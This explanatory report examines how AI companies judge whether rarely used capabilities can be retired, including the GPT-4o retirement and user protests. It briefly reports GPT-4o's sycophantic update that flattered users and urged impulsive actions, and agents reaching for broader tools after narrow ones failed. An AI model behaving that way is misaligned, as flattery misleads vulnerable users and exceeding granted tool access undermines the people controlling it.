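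Which tools are used most depends on the work. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports test runs in which 22.1% of Claude Code's calls fetched web pages and 50.4% handed work to another agent. The nearest categories in SWE-chat, which covers several coding agents, were 0.3% and 5.7%. A web tool that looks almost unused among open-source programmers can therefore be the second most used tool elsewhere.

### Inferring skills from conversations

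Developers estimate how much people use a model's skills by sorting conversations into topics. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this, now called Anthropic Insights. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are close together. A model names the groups and arranges them under broader headings. The system discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, and a final check removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information.

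The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and it identified the right broad category 94% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 5%, which suggests there were about 20 categories, so the test provides little evidence of how well Clio detects a rare skill. In a sample of 1 million real conversations, web and mobile app development was the largest category, at over 10%. The sample came from Claude's Free and Pro plans and left out business and API customers.

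OpenAI's figures also cover consumers only. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used an automated system to classify a representative sample of conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the study covered 1.5 million conversations, while a summary from Harvard describes a sample of about 1.1 million and notes that no researcher read users' messages. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. These categories are too broad to show whether anybody uses a particular skill.

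Anthropic uses finer categories in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. In *The Anthropic Economic Index Report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found more than 3,000 distinct work tasks, and the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) instead sorts conversations into more than 30 categories by what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15%. Translation has its own category, but a translation from Welsh would presumably count the same as one from Spanish.

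Sorting conversations into finer groups leaves many of them outside any group. When Baumann and colleagues grouped programmers' requests by topic, with a minimum of 520 requests per group, they got 20 groups, and 52.4% of the requests did not fit any of them. Clio also sets a minimum group size, to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how attackers might extract private information from Clio, gives 50 conversations as an example of this minimum.

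Anthropic plans to raise its minimums for releasing usage data, so outsiders will learn even less about rare uses. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how the company gave three outside research groups results from about 250,000 conversations each. Privacy testers then linked one topic to a popular open-source project because the topic's description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. The testers could not identify any users, but Anthropic decided that in future a tool would have to be "in extremely wide use" before it could appear in results this way. Anthropic can see more than it publishes because it switches off the minimums when it uses Clio to investigate abuse.

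A developer interested in one skill can have a model search conversations for it. Before the 2024 US elections, for example, Anthropic had a model pick out conversations about American politics and then sorted only those. False positives are a serious problem when the skill is rare, though. If 10 conversations in a million involve Perl, and the model wrongly reports Perl in 0.1% of the others, it will flag about 1,000 conversations by mistake and at most 10 correctly, so somebody has to check the flagged ones again. The question put to the model also needs a "not applicable" option. Anthropic warns that Claude will otherwise make a judgement about every conversation, even when there is almost no evidence to base it on.

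### What a count of zero allows

Suppose a company checks a random sample of sessions without making any mistakes and finds no use of a capability. If the true share of sessions that use it is p, the chance of finding none in n sessions is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting the probability of observing no uses to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. If the rate were any higher, more than 95% of such samples would contain at least one use, so 3/n is the upper limit at 95% confidence. The table shows this limit for a product with a billion sessions a week.

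| Sampled sessions, none with the capability | Highest rate still plausible | Sessions a week that could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 12 per million | 12,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 per million | 3,000 |
| 1,500,000 | 2 per million | 2,000 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.1 per million | 100 |

A capability could be used 3,000 times a week and still not appear in a sample the size of Clio's. Those uses could come from 3,000 people or from 30 people who each use it 100 times. In a product this large, even a tiny share of users can be a lot of people, as with the 0.1% who OpenAI said still chose GPT-4o each day.

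A missing topic group is much weaker evidence that a capability is unused than a count of zero is. If the system drops groups of fewer than 50 conversations, a use that appears 49 times in a sample of a million is left out of the results, although it would represent about 49,000 sessions a week. In a sample of 250,000, the same 49 conversations would represent about 196,000. The system may also have split the use among several groups, or put it in a larger group with a different name. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio "cannot conclusively prove the absence" of a pattern and is not useful for finding rare ones.

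The calculation also requires a random sample, and the studies of coding agents don't have one. TraceLab has 432,510 tool calls, but they come from only 43 people. Even if those people were a random sample of all developers, up to 6.7% of developers could still use a tool that none of the 43 used. The limit for SWE-chat's 589 users would be about 0.5%. Collecting more calls from the same people would barely lower these limits, since somebody who has no use for a tool this month will probably have none next month.

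Complete logs remove sampling error. If a company records every call to a tool and finds none for a year, it knows that nobody in the logged traffic called the tool in that time. It still needs to know whose traffic the logs leave out and whether the year was typical.

### Uses that the counts miss

The published studies leave out many of the customers most likely to depend on unusual functions. Clio's sample excluded organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic from keeping their data. The 2026 studies by outside researchers included no business or API customers, and their Claude Code conversations came only from consumers who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. A bank could rely on a function every day without appearing in any of these figures. If its contracts allow, Anthropic might be able to count how often customers use a tool or an API setting without keeping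 the content.

API usage data can also hide how many people use a product built on the API. If a medical software firm serves 100,000 patients through one account, a count of accounts records one user. In a separate study of how independently agents work, Anthropic drew 998,481 tool calls at random from its API. According to notes on the site jc-aiwiki, the researchers could see only individual calls, so they could not reconstruct whole sessions. They could still tell what kind of work the calls were for, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that nearly half were for software engineering. But they could not have learned how many people each customer served.

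Download counts also miss some use. Stein's figures for MCP servers leave out ready-made connectors in chatbots and many servers that run remotely, and Stein warns that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. Stein checked them against figures from Smithery, a directory that also counts uses. Software and IT tools made up about 90% of downloads but 80% of uses on Smithery, so downloads somewhat understate the use of other tools.

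A short sample can also miss seasonal use. In the United States, tax-related conversations with Claude were eight times as common on 14 April 2026 as on an average day in May. They remained about as common on the 15th, the filing deadline, then fell sharply the next day. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) used conversations from 5 to 12 February, so it could not have captured this peak. Anthropic has since replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling, which also shows that personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

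A full year of usage data covers tax season but may not include an emergency. For a function such as file recovery, the company would do better to estimate how often events like ransomware attacks happen and how much the function would save when they do.

Accessibility functions can look unused when a log records only changes to settings. A blind user might turn on spoken descriptions of images once and rely on them all day for years, but the log would show a single event. The company usually doesn't know which of its customers are disabled, so it would have to ask its customers, or organisations that represent disabled people, before treating a low count as a sign of low need.

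When an AI agent chooses which tools to call, usage counts also depend on how it makes that choice. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that coding agents called a tool more often when a project's instruction file for agents mentioned it by name. In *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), agents given different sets of tools used a Python tool throughout their work but called a tool for tracking competing hypotheses fewer than five times in most runs. An agent may rarely call such a tool because the tool is useless, or because its description doesn't make clear when it would help.

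Hiding a rarely used tool probably lowers its call count further, because the model has to look for it first, and the lower count then seems to justify having hidden it. In live use, GitHub's older method of choosing tools for Copilot had the right group of tools open in advance for only 19% of calls, compared with 72% for its newer method. The PRISM experiments found that how often an agent calls a tool is a poor guide to whether the task needs it. Before retiring a rarely used tool, a developer can therefore rewrite its description and give the agent tasks that need it.

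Usage counts can also be too high. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were producing keywords for search engines with Claude, and banned them. A company that counted such requests as ordinary demand would overestimate what it would lose by removing the capability.

### Switching a capability off to see who notices

Developers can also find hidden users by temporarily disabling the capability. On meyerweb, web standards writer Eric Meyer describes how browser makers do this in *No, Google Did Not Unilaterally Decide to Kill XSLT*. Google could build a switch that disables XSLT and turn it on in 1% of Chrome downloads. If no bug reports arrived, it would raise the percentage a little with each release and prepare to remove XSLT as the figure approached 100%. If too much broke, it would restore XSLT for everybody. Meyer says the real process is more complicated,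 but he understands this to be roughly Google's default. Such a test is useful even when a browser has usage counters, since Chrome's published figures for XSLT disagreed with each other.

Switching a function off for only 1% of users at first limits the damage, but it may not reveal much. Suppose people use the function 3,000 times a week and one failure in 100 leads to a bug report. The 1% test affects 30 uses a week, and the chance of getting no reports that week is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. The chance of getting none in four weeks is still 30%. If the test covers 10% of users, the chance of a week without reports falls to 5%. A company can therefore infer little from a lack of reports at first, and more as it widens the test.

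That assumes people report failures at a reasonable rate. If only one failure in 10,000 leads to a report, the company could switch the function off for everybody and still have a 74% chance of getting no reports that week. One of Meyer's readers objected that breaking a 20-year-old web page is unlikely to produce a bug report. The page's author may no longer maintain it, and a visitor who finds it broken can leave.

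Users may not complain when a company removes a tool that their agents needed. A person who clicks a button that no longer works knows that something is wrong, but an agent that has lost a tool may substitute another without its user finding out. The company could then mistake the lack of complaints for evidence that nobody needed the tool.

The company can look for such substitutions in its own records. For example, it can leave the tool on the agent's list but have it return a message that it is unavailable, then count the attempts and examine what the agent did next. This is somewhat dangerous, because agents in the ToolPrivBench tests often turned to broader tools after narrow ones failed. Comparing the overall success rates of users with and without the tool would be safer but almost useless for a rare function. If three sessions in a million need the tool and all of them fail, the success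 rate falls by 0.0003 percentage points.

Short planned outages are better at finding programs that depend on a function constantly. Google's engineers used them for Chubby, an internal service that many other Google systems relied on. If Chubby had been more reliable than promised in a quarter, they took it down on purpose so that teams who had wrongly assumed it would never fail found out early. An AI company could do the same with an API function, announcing an hour's outage some weeks before retiring it.

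A one-hour outage is too short to find occasional uses. A job that runs once a month has about a 1 in 730 chance of falling within that hour, and about a 1 in 30 chance of falling within a day-long outage. A program that automatically retries failed requests may also keep trying until the outage ends, so nobody notices the failure. Outages are a bad way to test whether emergency functions are needed, because they reveal the need only if they coincide with an emergency, which they then make worse.

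The company can also switch the function off by default and let people turn it back on. This gives better evidence of need than complaints do, because each person who turns it back on wants the function enough to look for the setting. The company can then ask those people what they use it for and whether a substitute would do. Their number is still only a minimum estimate of how many people need the function, because some users won't know that the setting exists, and in many workplaces only an administrator can change it.

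This arrangement lets a company wait for better evidence with little loss of security. If the model cannot operate the switch, prompt injection cannot trigger the function for anyone who has left it off. The company can then keep the switch available for a full year, through tax season and the annual accounts, before deciding whether to delete the function.

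## How users responded to the retirement of GPT-4o

In February 2026, OpenAI retired the entire GPT-4o model from ChatGPT after reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company had already reversed one decision to retire the model because of protests, and some users were still campaigning eight months after the February retirement.

### Removed, restored and removed again

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to it without a transition period. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, which suggests that the company did not expect many people to grieve over the model's retirement.

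Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying users could have the model back. He added that OpenAI would watch its usage when deciding how long to keep it, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

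In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a conversation about sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had selected, so people who chose the restored GPT-4o did not always get answers from it. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and education customers could keep using it until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular job.

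The API followed a slower timetable. On 17 February, OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the version that matched the one in ChatGPT, but kept three older versions dated May, August and November 2024. The May version was due to end on 23 October, according to the Chinese news report *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (凤凰网, 2026). *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) confirms that OpenAI shut down a group of old models that day. As of early December 2026, developers can still use the August and November versions.

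OpenAI announced on 14 October that it will shut those down on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although OpenAI promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. It gave the same notice for GPT-4.1 and two smaller models, so the short notice does not seem specific to GPT-4o.

### What 0.1% of users means

OpenAI did not say how many people the 0.1% represented, or whether it was a share of daily or weekly users. Quiroz-Gutierrez multiplied it by an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people. Other press reports got about 800,000 from an estimated 800 million weekly users. The larger number is right only if the 0.1% was a share of weekly users.

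Neither number includes people who used GPT-4o only on some days. For example, if 100,000 people chose it on an average day and each user chose it two days a week, 350,000 people used it in a week.

The percentage also depends on who could choose the model. Since August 2025 only paying customers could, but if OpenAI meant all users, the total included free users too. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users, which is still a small minority.

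Paying customers also had to find the model in a dropdown menu, and most people leave such menus alone. Figures that Altman released in August 2025 on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, give an idea of the effect. Before GPT-5, users had to select a reasoning model, and on a given day 7% of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users used one. Those shares rose to 24% and 7% with GPT-5, which could start reasoning without being told to. Willison (2025) took the earlier figures as a sign that few people had used the menu to switch from GPT-4o. Curiosity about a new model may explain some of the rise, but the menu had probably kept the numbers down.

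OpenAI therefore caused some of the low use it later cited. It made GPT-5 the default, limited GPT-4o to paying users who had to select it from a menu, and routed some of GPT-4o's most personal conversations to other models. GitHub's hidden Copilot tools raise the same problem.

The 0.1% is also evidence of strong demand from a few people, because everyone in it had paid and had sought out a model that OpenAI had already replaced. A default model, by contrast, can have hundreds of millions of users who would not notice if it were removed.

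### Who protested, and what they wanted

Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, published between August 2025 and March 2026 in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts, or about ten posts per account. Even the lowest estimate of GPT-4o's daily users is 16 times the number of accounts, so most of the people who lost the model probably never posted under the hashtag. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, but a signature does not show that the signer still used the model.

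GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into categories that Wu had defined. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
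| The public interest or ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal help and a shared history of working together | 11.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a post could have two reasons. They are also approximate, because Wu has so far checked how the reasons were sorted on only 200 posts, where one human coder and five AI models agreed fairly well but far from perfectly.

In 46% of the posts that contained a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o restored or kept. In about 12% they asked for a fairer transition, such as longer notice or a better substitute, and in 1% they wanted compensation.

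Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first protest more closely, using 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. Press reports have repeated the 27% figure, but it is a share of posts by people who joined a protest, so it can't be used to estimate how many GPT-4o users were attached to the model.

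Lai also tested whether how OpenAI made the change mattered. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to discuss users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but no more likely, within the margin of error, to use the language of grief. Among posts with words like "forced" or "imposed", 52% discussed rights, though there were only 31 such posts. These are correlations in what people wrote, but they are consistent with some of the anger being about having no say in the change, which a company can address without keeping a model forever.

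Many users threatened to leave. One wrote "I'm done" in a Reddit post that Platformer quoted. Such threats are weak evidence that people cancelled their subscriptions, and only OpenAI's records could show how many did.

Before the February retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez found some users setting up their own version of GPT-4o through the API. They could not copy the model because OpenAI has never released its weights. OpenAI also removed the version they knew best from the API four days after removing it from ChatGPT. A homemade version would presumably not switch emotional conversations to other models, as ChatGPT did, so the retirement may have removed a safeguard for these users.

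### Distress after losing an AI companion

People may exaggerate their grief when they post about it for an audience. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, looked for changes in distress across whole communities. They listed 30 cases in which a company altered or withdrew an AI that people used for companionship, including the removal of GPT-4o. For 19 of them, they had enough data to compare Reddit posts from the 90 days before with those from the two weeks after. They used software to classify about 7.1 million posts and comments by whether they showed signs of distress, and used three unrelated forums to check for wider trends.

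After an average disruption, the odds that a post showed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it showed stress rose by about 6%. The odds of suicidal language rose by about 11%, but the range of plausible values for that estimate includes no change. The researchers pooled the 19 events, so none of these figures is specific to GPT-4o. Except where people lost access altogether, the researchers usually included a change only if users had complained about it, so the average effect is probably larger than for product changes in general.

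Practical help seemed to make a difference. The odds of lonely language rose about 49% more when the company offered no help than when it offered some. Do and colleagues count both tools for exporting conversations and temporary access to the old model as help, so OpenAI helped when it gave paying users six more months of GPT-4o after the August protest. It also offered them newer models with settings for warmth and enthusiasm. But OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, one of the two models it had pointed to as improved, from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Anyone who had switched to GPT-5.1 from GPT-4o had to switch again within four weeks.

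The reversal may have prolonged some users' distress. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that people who believed a change could be undone got stuck repeatedly trying to fix it, while those who ended the relationship themselves felt more closure. GPT-4o's users had good reason to think protest worked, because it had worked in August. Wu found that posting peaked around the February retirement, although far fewer people were using the model then than before GPT-5.

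### OpenAI's reasons and the harms it left out

OpenAI said in January that it was retiring GPT-4o because its newer models had the warmth and creative abilities that users had asked for, and because nearly everyone had moved to GPT-5.2. It added that retiring models let it concentrate on the ones most people use. OpenAI gave similar reasons for a later batch of API shutdowns, citing better reliability and a simpler choice of models in an email that a developer shared in *Deprecation notice*. OpenAI did not mention harm to users in either case.

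Others thought harm was the real reason, or one of them. The Decoder relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer models. Altman had come close to saying so in October 2025, when he said that some users loved the model and that it was causing others harm. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, attributes the decision to the harm. The Journal's report is much better evidence, but it describes harm as a factor in the decision and does not show how much it counted.

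The timetable fits mixed motives. If the company had thought the model too dangerous to offer, it probably would not have kept it available to business customers for seven more weeks and to developers for eleven more months. But those customers are mostly not the lonely or distressed people the officials were worried about, and the company withdrew the version closest to ChatGPT's almost immediately.

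The clearest evidence of a fault in GPT-4o comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes an April 2025 update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update after three days. According to The Decoder, the earlier version that OpenAI restored was still prone to flattery.

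The evidence of serious harm consists mainly of allegations. In February 2026 a California judge combined 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most involving GPT-4o. GPT-4o would probably account for most cases even if it were no worse than other models, because it was the default in the most popular chatbot for well over a year. A fair comparison would need the number of cases per user for each model.

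The risk from GPT-4o may have fallen much less than its use, which was down to 0.1% of users. People who paid to keep it after OpenAI had replaced it were probably more attached to it than the average user, and the lawsuits blame attachment for much of the harm.

The same attachment is also the benefit that users said they would lose. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* reports the opposite view, that the campaign was itself a symptom of a model so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement. In the decision rule given earlier, Estrella's account would raise d, the value of each use over the best substitute, while the opposite view would raise H, the harm. The number of users or protests cannot show which view is right.

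It is unclear what users missed about GPT-4o. Many called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested whether they were less empathetic and found that they were not. If this result is correct, a replacement can match the old model on the quality users name and still be unacceptable to them.

### The models that went quietly

OpenAI retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, with the same notice. In the announcement, OpenAI singled out GPT-4o as needing special explanation, and press coverage describes no campaign to keep the other three. In November 2026 a developer asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 in the API until there was a replacement that behaved the same way, but the request drew only eight replies.

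Notice cannot explain this contrast, because it was the same in each case. Users' attachment to GPT-4o is a plausible explanation. It had been ChatGPT's default model for hundreds of millions of people, and some had spent more than a year talking to it about their lives. Its supporters had also been organised since August and had already persuaded OpenAI to restore it once.

The comparison is incomplete, however, because OpenAI published no usage figures for the other three models. If they had far fewer users than GPT-4o, one would expect a smaller protest over them regardless of users' attachment. The studies by Wu and Lai could not have detected such a protest because both collected posts by searching for #keep4o.

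*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compares Reddit posts written before and after Replika, a companionship app, removed erotic role-play in 2023 with posts written before and after OpenAI's move to GPT-5. Both changes angered users, but Replika's produced more sadness and more signs of poor mental health. On both services, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show these signs. Replika had removed only one feature and kept the companion itself, so the size of a technical change does not reliably predict how much it will distress users.

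Before retiring a model, a company could ask a sample of the model's remaining users what they use it for and how they would feel about losing it. Their answers would have distinguished a programmer who prefers o4-mini from someone who is emotionally attached to GPT-4o.

### Keeping a retired model

To make retirement less final, Anthropic committed in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences the model expressed about future models. One reason it gave was that users who value a particular model lose out when it is retired.

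A company that keeps a retired model's weights can restore the model if retiring it was a mistake, as Linux developers can restore a deleted driver. A stored model that nobody can reach also adds nothing to a product's attack surface, though thieves could still try to steal the weights. But storage alone does not help users who miss the model today, because they still cannot use it, and it would not count as practical help under Do and colleagues' criteria.

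Some of GPT-4o's supporters want OpenAI to do more than store the model. On 7 October 2026, a campaigner who posts as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, without the training data or methods, so that it would no longer have to run the model itself. He complained that OpenAI considered GPT-4o too old to offer but too valuable to release. Publishing the weights would give users lasting access, but nobody could then recall the model, correct its flattery or switch a suicidal user to a safer one. OpenAI reportedly found GPT-4o hard to control on its own servers, so losing these safeguards would be a serious drawback if the lawsuits' claims are even partly right.

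Some developers may be able to buy dedicated computing capacity from OpenAI and keep using a model after its shutdown date. This could suit a company that needs another year to rewrite its software, but a person who used GPT-4o for companionship is unlikely to be able to afford it.
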